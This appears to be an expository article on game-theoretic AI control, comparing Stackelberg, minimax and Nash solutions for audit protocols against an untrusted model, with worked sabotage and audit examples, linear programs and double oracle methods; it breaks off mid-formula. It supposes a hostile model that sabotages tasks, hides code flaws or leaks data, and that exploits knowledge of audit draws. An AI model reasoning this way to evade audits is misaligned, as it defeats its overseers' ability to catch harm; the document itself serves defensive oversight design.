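# Stackelberg and minimax solution concepts for AI control games

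## The model: one side commits, the other replies

An AI control game is a mathematical model of how an organisation supervises an AI system that it does not trust. The two players are the blue team, which designs the oversight, and the untrusted model, which is the AI system itself. The blue team chooses a protocol, a complete rule that determines, for every situation that can come up, which pieces of the system's work people or other programs will audit, which actions software will block, and what goes through unchecked. The untrusted model may have aims that conflict with the blue team's. It is assumed to be competent, so it knows the protocol and picks the reply that serves it best.

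Games with this order of moves are named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. He used one to argue that a firm gains if it can fix its output before its only rival does (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024, *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*). The leader moves first and the follower replies. Most of the mathematics here comes from security applications, where the leader is a defender and the follower is an attacker.

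### Why the protocol comes first, and in the open

The blue team moves first because it writes its protocol, and usually turns it into software, before the model starts work. That the model knows the protocol is a stronger assumption. The case for it comes from computer security, where engineers have long avoided relying on a secret design to keep a system safe. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, lists this as a design principle called "open design". The principle, reprinted in full on the Shostack + Friends Blog (2005), is to rely instead on keys and passwords, which are easier to protect, and let reviewers inspect the mechanism. The paper adds that keeping a widely distributed system secret is not realistic. The Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs had taken the same view of ciphers in the nineteenth century.

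Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, apply the argument to AI oversight. They concede that an attacker will rarely see a whole auditing policy, but note that parts of it leak, such as which samples tend to get a second look. They call the assumption of an observed policy a "conservative design principle" because a policy that holds up under partial leakage will probably also hold up in milder conditions. They mostly consider human attackers, such as annotators who corrupt training feedback, and prefer not to attribute agency to the AI model. A control game, by contrast, treats the model as the attacker. The assumption that the policy is observed could still be too pessimistic if the model has not observed any of it.

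A deterministic protocol always does the same thing in the same situation, so a model that knows it can predict every audit. A randomised protocol picks among actions with fixed probabilities. The blue team announces the probabilities but keeps the draw, meaning the outcome on a given occasion, secret, so a model that knows the protocol still doesn't know everything the blue team will do. In Saltzer and Schroeder's terms, the probabilities are part of the design and the draw is the key. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern described a game of this kind in their founding book on game theory. One player chooses a randomised strategy, and the other replies knowing the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. According to Leonardos and Melolidakis (2018), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, von Neumann and Morgenstern used this game to explain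 what a best way of playing could mean.

### The definitions

Let *i* stand for any of the blue team's deterministic protocols and *j* for any of the model's possible courses of action. These are the pure strategies. Each pair gives the blue team a payoff $u_B(i,j)$ and the model a payoff $u_M(i,j)$, where higher is better; an expected loss is an expected payoff with its sign reversed. A mixed strategy *x* for the blue team is a list of probabilities $x_i$ that add up to one. Against the reply *j* it earns on average

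$$u_B(x,j)=\sum_i x_i\,u_B(i,j),$$

and the model's average payoff $u_M(x,j)$ has the same form. A best response to *x* is a reply that gives the model at least as much as any other:

$$BR(x)=\{\,j : u_M(x,j)\ge u_M(x,k)\ \text{for every } k\,\}.$$

A game is zero-sum if $u_B(i,j)+u_M(i,j)=0$ for every pair, so one side's gain is the other's loss. All other games are general-sum. A game can easily fail to be zero-sum. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) mentions the cost of mounting an attack, which matters to the attacker but may hardly affect the defender.

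A cautious blue team might plan for the worst reply the model could possibly make, whether or not the model would want to make it. That is the maximin strategy, the *x* that achieves

$$\max_x\ \min_j\ u_B(x,j),$$

the best result the blue team can guarantee in its own payoffs. A blue team bent on frustrating the model would instead choose the minimax strategy, the *x* that achieves

$$\min_x\ \max_j\ u_M(x,j),$$

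and so holds the model's best attainable payoff as low as possible.

A Nash equilibrium describes two sides that choose without seeing each other. It is a pair $(x^*,y^*)$, where *y* is a mixed strategy for the model, such that neither side gains by departing alone:

$$u_B(x^*,y^*)\ge u_B(x,y^*)\ \text{for every } x,\qquad u_M(x^*,y^*)\ge u_M(x^*,y)\ \text{for every } y.$$

In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium the blue team commits first, and the model replies with a best response, choosing the one the blue team likes best if it has several. The blue team's payoff is

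$$\max_x\ \max_{j\in BR(x)}\ u_B(x,j).$$

Under the Stackelberg formula, the blue team assumes the model will choose the reply that serves it best, whereas under maximin it allows for any reply, including ones that hurt the model itself. In zero-sum games the two formulas agree, because the model's best reply is also the worst one for the blue team. By von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, all four concepts then give the blue team the same result.

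Outside that class, a Stackelberg leader needs to know the follower's payoffs. Korzhyk and colleagues observe that the follower does not need to know the leader's payoffs, only the probabilities with which the leader chooses its actions. Needing the follower's payoffs is awkward for a blue team, which may be unsure of the model's real aims.

### A game with two rows and two columns

Korzhyk and colleagues illustrate the difference between the concepts with a small game. The leader picks a row and the follower picks a column. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first and the follower's second.

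| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **b** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The actions are abstract, but the payoffs fit an audit. Let *a* mean leaving a task unchecked and *b* auditing it, and let *c* mean cheating and *d* working honestly. Auditing then lowers the blue team's payoff by one unit whatever the model does, and honest work raises that payoff by two units compared with cheating. The model does well if it cheats when unaudited or works honestly when audited.

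Suppose first that both sides choose at the same time. Row *a* gives the leader more than row *b* in either column (1 against 0, and 3 against 2), so the leader plays *a*. The follower can work this out and plays *c*. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore (*a*, *c*), and the leader gets 1.

If the leader instead commits to *a* and the follower sees this before replying, the follower still answers *c*. If the leader commits to *b*, the follower prefers *d*, which gives the follower 1 instead of 0, and the leader gets 2. The best deterministic commitment is therefore *b*, a row the leader would never choose in simultaneous play. The commitment has to be binding, though. Conitzer (2016) points out in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* that merely announcing *b* would achieve nothing, because the leader would want to switch back to *a* afterwards and gain one more unit, and a follower who foresaw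 this would play *c* anyway. In the audit example, a blue team that promises audits but can quietly skip them gets only 1.

The leader does better still by committing to probabilities. Suppose it plays *a* with probability *p*. The follower then expects *p* from column *c* and 1 − *p* from column *d*, so it chooses *d* whenever *p* is below one half. The leader's payoff against *d* is 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*, which rises with *p*, so the leader should raise *p* towards one half but no further. It gets 2.49 at *p* = 0.49, and its payoff approaches 2.5 as *p* approaches one half. The follower's expected payoff falls towards one half, from 1 in the Nash equilibrium.

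The gain depends on the follower not seeing the result of the draw before it moves. Conitzer therefore distinguishes committing to odds from randomly choosing a pure strategy to commit to, since in the second case the follower sees the result first. Here the follower would answer *a* with *c* and *b* with *d*, so a leader who chose by flipping a fair coin would get 1 or 2 with equal probability. Its average would be 1.5, less than the 2 it could get by committing to *b* outright.

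The maximin and minimax strategies also differ in the same table. If the leader plays *a* with probability *p*, its worst case is column *c*, which gives it *p*. The maximin strategy is therefore *a* for certain, with a guarantee of 1. The follower can always get the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, which is smallest when *p* is one half, so the minimax strategy is an even mix. The even mix also happens to be the best commitment in this game. If the 3 in the upper right cell were a 1, the best commitment would be *b* for certain, worth 2, but the minimax strategy would still be an even mix. Korzhyk and colleagues give a security example with three targets and a single unit of protection. The targets are equally attractive to the attacker, but the defender gains more from catching the attacker at some than at others. The minimax strategy covers each target with probability 1/3, while the maximin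 strategy covers them with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11.

### What happens when the model is indifferent

At exactly one half, the follower in the small game is indifferent between the columns, but its choice matters to the leader, who gets 2.5 if the follower chooses *d* and 0.5 if it chooses *c*. Such ties are common in security games. Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018), in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*, explain that a good defence uses no more resources on any target than it needs to, which in most cases leaves the attacker indifferent between several targets.

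The strong convention lets the follower break ties in the leader's favour, and the weak convention lets it break them against the leader:

$$f^{S}(x)\in\arg\max_{j\in BR(x)}u_B(x,j),\qquad f^{W}(x)\in\arg\min_{j\in BR(x)}u_B(x,j).$$

The weak convention seems the natural choice for oversight, since nobody expects a hostile model to break ties in the blue team's favour, but under it a best commitment may not exist. In the small game, the leader earns 2 + *p* for every *p* below one half, so a slightly larger *p* is always better, but at one half the payoff drops to 0.5. The strong convention solves this by giving the leader the limiting payoff of 2.5. This assumption is usually harmless, because the leader can shift its probabilities slightly to make the reply it wants strictly better for the follower. Playing *a* with probability 0.499 earns the leader only 0.001 less than the limit, however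 the follower breaks ties.

Guo and colleagues show where this defence breaks down. In their example, a defender has one patrol, four targets, and four permitted routes, each covering a fixed set of targets. The strong equilibrium mixes three of the routes equally and gives the defender a payoff of −1/3, assuming that the attacker chooses the second target. No small change in the odds makes that target the attacker's strict favourite, because putting less weight on the first route makes the first target more tempting, and any other change makes the third or fourth target more tempting. If the defender stays close to this mix, it can guarantee at most about −2/3. A quite different mix, half on the first route and half on the fourth, guarantees almost −1/2. A blue team could have the same problem if its audits came in fixed bundles, for example if a reviewer had to read either a whole session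 or none of it. It should then check whether a small shift in its odds produces the reply it is counting on.

### What commitment guarantees

In the small game the leader gained by committing. In two-player games generally, a leader who commits to the best mixed strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, as von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*.

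The argument for the Nash case is short. Take any Nash equilibrium $(x^*,y^*)$ and let the leader commit to $x^*$. Every action that the follower uses in $y^*$ is a best response to $x^*$, or the follower would not be using it. Under the strong convention the follower now picks the best response that suits the leader most, and the best of several outcomes cannot be worse than the average of them that the leader received in the equilibrium:

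$$\max_{j\in BR(x^*)}u_B(x^*,j)\ \ge\ u_B(x^*,y^*).$$

The leader's optimal commitment is at least as good as $x^*$, and the claim follows.

A version of the theorem holds even without friendly tie-breaking. In an earlier report, *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, von Stengel and Zamir (2004) found that the leader's possible payoffs then form an interval, which is a single point in all but specially constructed games. The lowest payoff in the interval is at least as high as the leader's worst Nash payoff, and the highest is at least as high as its best Nash payoff.

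The guarantee extends to correlated equilibrium, in which a trusted device draws a pair of actions from a known distribution and privately tells each side its part, and neither side gains by disobeying. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, by Conitzer, explains why. Finding the leader's best correlated equilibrium is a maximisation problem with two sets of conditions, one to make the leader willing to obey and one to make the follower willing. A leader bound by its commitment doesn't need the first set, and removing conditions never lowers a maximum. The remaining problem always has an optimal solution in which the follower receives the same advice every time, which is equivalent to the leader committing to a mixed strategy. Most of these conclusions fail with three or more players, so a protocol that faces several models with separate aims cannot rely on them.

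Committing to a pure strategy carries no such guarantee. It raised the leader's payoff from 1 to 2 in the table above, but a rock-paper-scissors player who commits to rock will lose to paper every time. Committing to each move with probability one third does not lower that player's expected payoff. Leonardos and Melolidakis consider games without accidental ties, meaning that no mixed strategy has more pure best responses than actions it plays with positive probability. If the leader's optimal commitment in such a game is pure, it forms a Nash equilibrium with the follower's reply. The leader must therefore randomise to get a higher payoff than in every Nash equilibrium of the game.

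A blue team designing a protocol first has to settle whether its game is zero-sum, because if it is, the team can work from its own losses without considering the model's aims. It also has to find the best commitment. Trying every possible set of odds is almost feasible with two rows, but not with many tasks and many ways to share out the audits. Finally, the team has to decide whether randomising is worth the trouble of keeping the draw secret. Randomising improved on the best deterministic commitment by half a unit in the two-by-two game, but it gains nothing in some other games.

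## One audit for three tasks: the zero-sum case

Suppose an untrusted model works on three tasks. The blue team would lose 6 units from sabotage on task 1, 3 on task 2 and 2 on task 3. It has time to audit only one task, and an audit always catches sabotage before it does harm. The model can sabotage one task, and it gains whatever the blue team loses, so the game is zero-sum. The table gives the blue team's loss in each case.

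| | Sabotage task 1 | Sabotage task 2 | Sabotage task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Audit task 1** | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| **Audit task 2** | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| **Audit task 3** | 6 | 3 | 0 |

If the blue team always audits task 1, a model that knows this sabotages task 2, and the loss is 3. Always auditing task 2 or task 3 lets the model sabotage task 1, for a loss of 6. The best deterministic protocol therefore has a loss of 3.

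Picking the task uniformly at random is worse. Each task then goes unaudited with probability 2/3, so the model sabotages task 1 and the expected loss is 6 × 2/3 = 4. But suppose the blue team audits task 1 with probability 2/3 and task 2 with probability 1/3, and never audits task 3. The expected loss is then 2 whichever task the model sabotages: 6 × 1/3 for task 1, 3 × 2/3 for task 2, and the full 2 for task 3.

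The best randomised protocol is never worse than the best deterministic one, because a deterministic protocol is a randomised protocol that puts probability 1 on one action. A randomised protocol with badly chosen probabilities can be worse than the best deterministic one. In this game, a randomised protocol beats always auditing task 1 only if it audits task 1 more than half the time and task 2 at least occasionally.

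### Finding the odds

Let $d_i$ be the damage from sabotage of task *i* and $c_i$ the probability that the blue team audits it. The model expects $(1-c_i)d_i$ from task *i* and picks the task where this is largest. If a single task stands out as the most attractive, the blue team can move some audit probability to it from another task and so lower its loss. At the best odds, then, the model must be indifferent between the tasks the blue team audits. For tasks 1 and 2 this means

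$$6(1-c_1)=3(1-c_2),\qquad c_1+c_2=1,$$

which gives $c_1=2/3$, $c_2=1/3$ and an expected loss of 2. Task 3 is worth only 2 to the model even with no audits at all, so the blue team can ignore it.

With many tasks it is easier to leave the search to a computer. The problem is a linear program, meaning that the quantity to minimise and all the conditions are sums of unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers:

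$$\text{minimise } v\quad\text{subject to}\quad (1-c_i)\,d_i\le v\ \text{ for every } i,\qquad \sum_i c_i\le 1,\qquad c_i\ge 0.$$

The number *v* is an upper bound on the model's expected payoff from any task, and the program makes *v* as small as the audit budget allows. Computers can solve such programs in time polynomial in their size.

With two audits, the probabilities may add up to 2, though none may exceed 1. The best probabilities are then 5/6, 2/3 and 1/2 for tasks 1, 2 and 3, and the loss falls from 2 to 1. Always auditing tasks 1 and 2 would instead give a loss of 2, the same as a single well-randomised audit.

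Sometimes a formula can replace the program. Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott (2025) derived explicit protection probabilities for any number of assets and defensive resources, with conditions on rewards and costs that keep them feasible. The three-task game shows why such conditions matter. Making the model indifferent between all three tasks gives $c_i=1-v/d_i$ with *v* = 2. If task 3 were worth 1 instead of 2, the same calculation would give it a negative audit probability, and the blue team would have to drop it and solve for the other two.

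### Why the order of moves makes no difference

With deterministic choices, the blue team's loss depends heavily on who goes first. If the blue team must announce a fixed audit, it loses 3. If the model must announce which task it will sabotage, the blue team audits that task and loses nothing. When both sides can randomise, the blue team's expected loss is between 0 and 3 and is the same whoever goes first.

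The blue team's odds already guarantee a loss of no more than 2. Now let the model choose first, and let it sabotage task 1 with probability 1/3, task 2 with probability 2/3 and task 3 never. If the blue team audits task 1, it loses 3 × 2/3 = 2. If it audits task 2, it loses 6 × 1/3 = 2, and if it audits task 3, it loses 2 + 2 = 4. So the model can guarantee itself 2 even when the blue team knows its odds. Writing *L*(*x*, *y*) for the expected loss when the blue team uses the odds *x* and the model uses *y*,

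$$\min_x\max_y L(x,y)=\max_y\min_x L(x,y)=2.$$

Von Neumann's minimax theorem establishes this equality for every zero-sum game in which each side has finitely many pure strategies and can randomise over them. The common number is the value of the game. (The equality can fail for a player that forgets its own earlier moves, which a later section takes up.)

The model attacks the less valuable task twice as often, which looks odd at first. *The Compleat Strategyst* (Williams, 1954), a RAND primer on game theory, describes the same pattern in a game with two installations, one worth three times as much as the other. The defender can protect one installation and the attacker can strike one. The defender should protect the more valuable installation three times out of four, and the attacker should strike the less valuable one equally often. An attacker who favoured the more valuable installation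 would usually find it defended.

A model that knows the blue team's odds doesn't need to randomise, because every task gives it 2. It needs to randomise only when the blue team might anticipate its choice. The model's optimal odds aren't unique, because 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 would also guarantee it 2.

Zhang, Yue and Fang (2022) note in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* that the theorem makes Nash and Stackelberg equilibria coincide in zero-sum games. The blue team's best odds are therefore still 2/3, 1/3 and 0 if the model doesn't know the protocol and both sides choose blind, and publishing those odds doesn't worsen the team's expected result. Dalkey (1964) recalled in *Games and Simulations* that military analysts at RAND found it appealing that a player could announce a minimax strategy beforehand without losing any expected gain. The blue team still has to keep the draw secret.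 A model that sees it will attack task 2 whenever the blue team audits task 1, and task 1 otherwise, for an average of 3 × 2/3 + 6 × 1/3 = 4.

### When a fixed protocol is already optimal

Suppose instead that nobody can audit task 3, perhaps because its output takes effect immediately, and that sabotaging it would cost 4.

| | Sabotage task 1 | Sabotage task 2 | Sabotage task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
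| **Audit task 1** | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| **Audit task 2** | 6 | 0 | 4 |

The model can always get 4 from task 3, so no choice of audit probabilities can bring the loss below 4. Auditing task 1 every time keeps the loss at exactly 4, so the blue team doesn't need to randomise its audits or keep them secret.

The cell for auditing task 1 and sabotaging task 3 is a saddle point. Its loss is the largest in its row, so the model has no better reply, and tied for the smallest in its column, so the blue team has no better audit. If a zero-sum table has a saddle point, the blue team has an optimal deterministic protocol. A table has a saddle point exactly when the smallest of the row maxima equals the largest of the column minima. In the original game these numbers are 3 and 0, so it has no saddle point.

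A deterministic protocol can also be optimal without a saddle point, when only the model needs to randomise. Suppose the model has two options, and the blue team has three protocols. The first loses 1 against either option, the second loses 0 and 2, and the third loses 2 and 0. No cell in this payoff table is a saddle point, but the first protocol is still optimal, because a model that picks each option half the time makes every protocol lose 1 on average.

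Saddle points become rare as tables of random entries grow. Williams gives the chance of one as two in three for a two-by-two table, three in ten for three by three, and below one in a thousand for nine by nine. Real oversight problems are not random tables, and a single large risk that no audit can affect, as in this example, is enough to produce a saddle point. The linear program handles such cases correctly, but Williams warns that the hand method for mixed strategies usually gives wrong answers in them, and admits to making this mistake in one of the book's examples. It is therefore worth looking for a saddle point before working out odds by hand.

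### When there are too many protocols to list

The short linear program works because the loss depends only on how often the blue team audits the sabotaged task. If checking two related tasks together reveals more than checking each alone, a protocol has to specify combinations of tasks, and the number of combinations grows quickly. There are 9,880 ways to choose three tasks out of 40. *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) models a defending team that chooses which parts of a map each member can see. The team has at most 2^(defenders × map points) pure strategies, so two defenders on a ten-point map could have about a million. Dalkey gave the size of games as one of two reasons military analysts lost interest in game theory. Games with attack and defence on both sides looked hopeless to solve even on the most powerful computers of the time.

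McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, introduced a way round this, the double oracle method. An oracle here is a routine that takes one side's current odds and finds the other side's best response among all its pure strategies. The method goes as follows:

1. Start with a few pure strategies for each side.
2. Solve the small game that contains only those strategies, for example with a linear program.
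3. Use the oracles to find each side's best response in the full game to the other side's current odds.
4. Compute two bounds. The model's best response shows the most the blue team can lose with its current odds, which is an upper bound on the value. The blue team's best response shows the least it can lose against the model's current odds, which is a lower bound.
5. If the bounds meet, or come close enough, stop. Otherwise add the new best responses to the small game and return to step 2.

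Here is the three-task game, starting with one audit and one act of sabotage, both on task 1.

| Round | Audits in the small game | Sabotage in the small game | Solution of the small game | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | task 1 | task 1 | audit 1, sabotage 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | task 1 | tasks 1 and 2 | audit 1, sabotage 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | tasks 1 and 2 | tasks 1 and 2 | audit odds 2/3, 1/3; sabotage odds 1/3, 2/3 | 2 | 2 |

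In round 1 the model would do better to sabotage task 2, so the method adds that column to the game. In round 2 the blue team should then audit task 2. In round 3 neither side can improve by switching to any strategy in the full game, including those for task 3, so the method has solved the whole game without adding the third row or column.

The method always finishes, because each round that fails the test adds at least one strategy and there are only finitely many. Whether it saves any work depends on the game and the starting point. In the three-task example, if the method starts from task 3 on both sides, it takes five rounds and ends up including every row and column.

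McMahan and colleagues tested the double oracle method on a robot that had to cross a room while an opponent placed sensors to watch it. On a grid of 135 by 113 cells with 92 possible sensor placements, the full linear program took 8,713 seconds, while the double oracle method took 18 seconds over 30 rounds. Part of that gap came from the linear program running short of memory, but the double oracle method was also much faster on smaller grids. It was fast partly because finding the robot's best response is a shortest-path problem, for which fast algorithms exist.

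Such speed is common in practice but not guaranteed. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, report that tens or hundreds of rounds usually suffice, even for games far too large to list. They also constructed games in which the method takes far more rounds. In one, each player names a whole number below some limit, and the larger number wins one point, or two points if it is larger by exactly one. Both players should name the largest number allowed. But the best response to a small number is the next one up, so the method climbs one step at a time. A game with *k* short moves can encode a limit of $2^k$, so the number of rounds is exponential in *k*.

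Good starting strategies can greatly reduce the number of best-response searches. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CAP-DO*, studied inspection games that a defender must re-solve whenever the value of the targets changes. They trained a program on solved games to propose 50 starting strategies for each side of a new game. With 40 targets, of which the defender inspects three and the attacker attacks three, each side has 9,880 pure strategies, and the full table would have almost 98 million cells. The method brought the gap between the bounds below 5 per cent of the game's payoff scale within ten rounds of additions in all 150 test cases. It needed 4.4 best-response searches on average, compared with 9.3 when a hand-written rule chose the starting strategies.

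The same experiments show why both bounds matter. In a smaller version with 16 targets, checking only for a better attack had a false-acceptance rate of 36 or 9 per cent, depending on how the program had been trained. Round 2 of the three-task example would also pass that check because the model has no better reply, even though the blue team is losing 3 in a game whose value is 2.

These guarantees assume that the oracles are exact. For a blue team, the oracle least likely to be exact is the one that searches for the untrusted model's best reply. If it misses an attack, the upper bound is too low and the protocol looks safer than it is.

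### Learning the odds by repeated play

The blue team can also simulate the game by having two simple learning programs play it against each other many times. After each round, each program calculates how well each of its pure strategies would have done. A program's regret is its total loss so far minus the total loss it would have had by always playing the best single pure strategy in hindsight. A learning rule is no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks to zero.

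The standard example is multiplicative weights. The program gives each pure strategy a weight and plays it with probability proportional to that weight. After each round, it multiplies every weight by $e^{-\eta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the loss that strategy would have suffered and $\eta$ is a small learning rate. Suppose the blue team's program starts with equal weights and $\eta=0.1$, and the red team sabotages task 1 in the first round. The weight on auditing task 1 doesn't change, because that audit would have lost nothing. The other two weights fall to $e^{-0.6}\approx 0.55$ times their starting values, so the probabilities move from one third each to 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26.

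If both sides learn this way, the blue team's average odds over *T* rounds approach the best odds. Write $\bar L$ for the average loss, $\bar x$ for the blue team's average odds, *v* for the value, and $R_B$ and $R_M$ for the two regrets. Then

$$\max_j L(\bar x,j)\ \le\ \bar L+\frac{R_M}{T}\ \le\ v+\frac{R_B+R_M}{T}.$$

The first inequality holds because a model with little regret has earned almost as much as the best fixed sabotage would have. The second holds because a blue team with little regret has lost only slightly more than the best fixed audit would have, and that audit loses at most *v* against the model's average odds. With a suitable learning rate, regret grows no faster than the square root of *T*. For the three-task game, this guarantees average odds within 0.1 of the optimum after about 8,000 rounds, and each further decimal place of accuracy takes a hundred times as many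 rounds. A linear program is far better for a game this small, but learning becomes useful when the table is too large to write down.

Recent work combines learning with the double oracle method, so the programs learn over a growing list of strategies. In an earlier version, online double oracle, the distance from equilibrium shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{k\ln k/T}$, where *k* is the number of strategies on the longer of the two final lists. That version resets all weights to equal values whenever a strategy joins the list. In *Virtual Double Oracle*, Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki (2026) instead give each new strategy the weight it would have had if it had been on the list from the start. They can compute this weight from a single number, the new strategy's loss against the opponent's average play so far. If two existing strategies have weights 2 and 1 and a new one gets weight 3, the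 program plays them with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. A reset would give each a probability of 1/3.

This improves the rate to $\sqrt{k/T}$, provided newly added strategies don't get too large a share of play. For a thousand strategies, the gain is a factor of about 2.6, ignoring constants. The rate applies only to the strategies found so far, so the blue team still needs a final best-response search over the full game. In experiments on Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker, the new method found the strategies it needed after about 20 best-response searches, compared with about 55 with resets. But when the researchers made the oracles unreliable, for example by replacing one move in ten with a random one, the method did worse than resetting in two games out of three. A variant that gives the past less weight did best, though the researchers chose the amount of discounting after seeing the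 results.

### One irreversible disaster

An expected loss of 2 sounds like an average over many repetitions, and a blue team that fears a single irreversible disaster may not get many. Williams raises a similar worry about two gambles that both average zero, one with stakes of 1 and the other with stakes of 1,000. A player with limited means may rightly fear being ruined by the larger stakes. Williams replies that such a player has written down the wrong payoffs, because the table should contain what each outcome is worth to the player.

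For a single disaster, let the loss be 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The expected loss is then the probability of disaster, which is meaningful even if the game is played only once. Suppose that undetected sabotage of tasks 1, 2 and 3 would cause a disaster with probability 6, 3 and 2 per cent. Always auditing task 1 leaves a 3 per cent chance of disaster, because the model will sabotage task 2 instead. Choosing the audited task at random, with the best probabilities, lowers the chance to 2 per cent. This leaves the most dangerous task unaudited a third of the time, which may feel reckless, but always auditing that task would let the model sabotage another with no risk of detection.

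Williams has a wartime example with the same structure. Two bombers fly together and only one carries the bomb. If a fighter attacks the carrier, the carrier survives 80 per cent of the time in the better-protected position and 60 per cent of the time in the other. Always carrying the bomb in the better-protected position gets it through 80 per cent of the time. Using that position two times out of three raises the chance to 86⅔ per cent, which cuts the risk of failure on any one mission by a third.

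Randomising the audit lowers the risk but may not make it small. If the blue team faces the three-task game on 50 independent occasions, a 2 per cent risk each time gives a 64 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe, compared with 78 per cent for the fixed audit. Two randomised audits per occasion would reduce the chance to 39 per cent. A blue team that finds this unacceptable needs more audits, or fewer tasks that can cause a catastrophe.

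Disasters of different sizes are harder to handle, because a blue team might feel that a loss of 6 is much more than twice as bad as a loss of 3. Suppose it squares the losses to get 36, 9 and 4. Randomising still helps. Auditing task 1 every time now leads to a loss of 9, while auditing the three tasks with probabilities 4/5, 1/5 and 0 guarantees an expected loss of at most 7.2. But Williams points out that a game rarely stays zero-sum after such a correction, because the opponent need not share the new scale. If the model still counts the damage as 6, 3 and 2, the blue team is still guaranteed 7.2 but can do better. Auditing task 1 with probability 0.67 and task 2 with probability 0.33 makes the model slightly prefer to attack task 2, which reduces the blue team's expected loss to about 6 on its own scale.

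## A model that may be honest or hostile: when the game is zero-sum

The three-task game left out the drawbacks of oversight. Audits take reviewers' time and delay finished work, and a blue team that blocked everything would be perfectly safe but get nothing done. The blue team may also not know whether its model is hostile. It wants useful work from an honest model and wants to prevent harm from a hostile one, so it has two aims, while a hostile model has only one. A blue team that commits first can still solve this as a zero-sum game, even though it looks like a general-sum game.

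### Two aims against one

Let $U(x)$ be the usefulness of an honest model's work under the protocol *x*, and let $S(x,y)$ be the safety that remains when a hostile model replies with the attack *y*. Both are payoffs, so higher is better. An honest model plans no attacks, so *U* depends only on the protocol. The blue team combines the two with a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

$$wS(x,y)+(1-w)U(x).$$

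A hostile model picks the attack that makes *S* as small as possible. Once the blue team has fixed its protocol, the second term is the same number for every attack, and multiplying *S* by a positive *w* doesn't change which attack makes it smallest. The attack that minimises safety therefore also minimises the blue team's whole payoff, and the best commitment solves

$$\max_x\ \min_y\ \big[\,wS(x,y)+(1-w)U(x)\,\big].$$

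This is the maximin problem of a zero-sum game. The hostile model gains nothing from making an honest model less useful, but the blue team can plan as if it did. If *i* stands for a deterministic protocol and $x_i$ for its probability, the linear program is

$$\text{maximise } wv+(1-w)\sum_i x_iU(i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad v\le\sum_i x_iS(i,y)\ \text{ for every } y,$$

where the probabilities add up to one and *v* is the safety that the blue team can guarantee. If there are too many protocols to list, the double oracle method works here as well. Griffin, Thomson and colleagues (2026), in *Games for AI Control*, formalised control evaluations as a leader-follower game with a reduction of this kind.

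### What the weight means

A blue team can treat *w* as a statement of its priorities. It tries several values, looks at the safety and usefulness that each one produces, and chooses the combination it prefers. It can also derive *w* from its beliefs. Let *h* be the probability that the model is hostile, *a* the value of one unit of safety if it is, and *b* the value of one unit of usefulness if it isn't. The expected payoff is $haS+(1-h)bU$. Dividing by $ha+(1-h)b$ doesn't affect any choice, and it gives

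$$w=\frac{ha}{ha+(1-h)b}.$$

If the chance of hostility is 1% and a unit of safety is worth 99 times as much as a unit of usefulness, then *w* is 0.5. A blue team that considers hostility and honesty equally likely, and values a unit of safety the same as a unit of usefulness, would have the same *w*.

The same reduction is useful outside AI. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, study a defender who has to tell attackers from ordinary users, for example on a social network with fraudulent accounts. With probability *p* the user is an attacker, who chooses its behaviour to suit its purpose. Otherwise the user is ordinary and behaves according to known frequencies. False alarms on ordinary users lower the defender's payoff by an amount that depends only on the defender's rule. Dritsoula and colleagues divide the defender's payoff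 by *p*, which gives the loss from false alarms a weight of $(1-p)/p$, or 99 if one user in a hundred is an attacker. They show that the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game and that a linear program solves it.

The paper's result relies on the defender gaining from a detection exactly what the attacker loses. The paper considers this plausible for a malicious app in an online store. When the store removes the app, the app's owner loses future advertising income, and legitimate apps can show those advertisements instead.

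### An example with two protocols

Suppose a hostile model can either hide a flaw in its code or leak data in the files it sends out. Under protocol 1, reviewers read the code. Under protocol 2, they read the outgoing files, which delays more of the work. The model finds out which review it faced only after acting. Safety is the probability of preventing the harm.

| | Safety against a flaw | Safety against a leak | Worst-case safety | Usefulness |
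|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Protocol 1** | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| **Protocol 2** | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| **Even mixture** | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Let *w* be 0.5. If the blue team always uses protocol 1, a hostile model leaks data, and the score is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65. If the team always uses protocol 2, a hostile model inserts a hidden flaw, and the score is 0.45. If the team uses each protocol with probability 0.5, the score is 0.70.

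To see where mixing stops being worthwhile, let *q* be the probability of protocol 1. Safety is 0.4 + 0.6*q* against a flaw and 1 − 0.6*q* against a leak, and usefulness is 0.5 + 0.4*q*. While *q* is below one half, the model prefers the flaw, and raising *q* improves both safety and usefulness. The blue team should therefore never use protocol 1 less than half the time. Above one half the model prefers the leak, and the score is

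$$w(1-0.6q)+(1-w)(0.5+0.4q),$$

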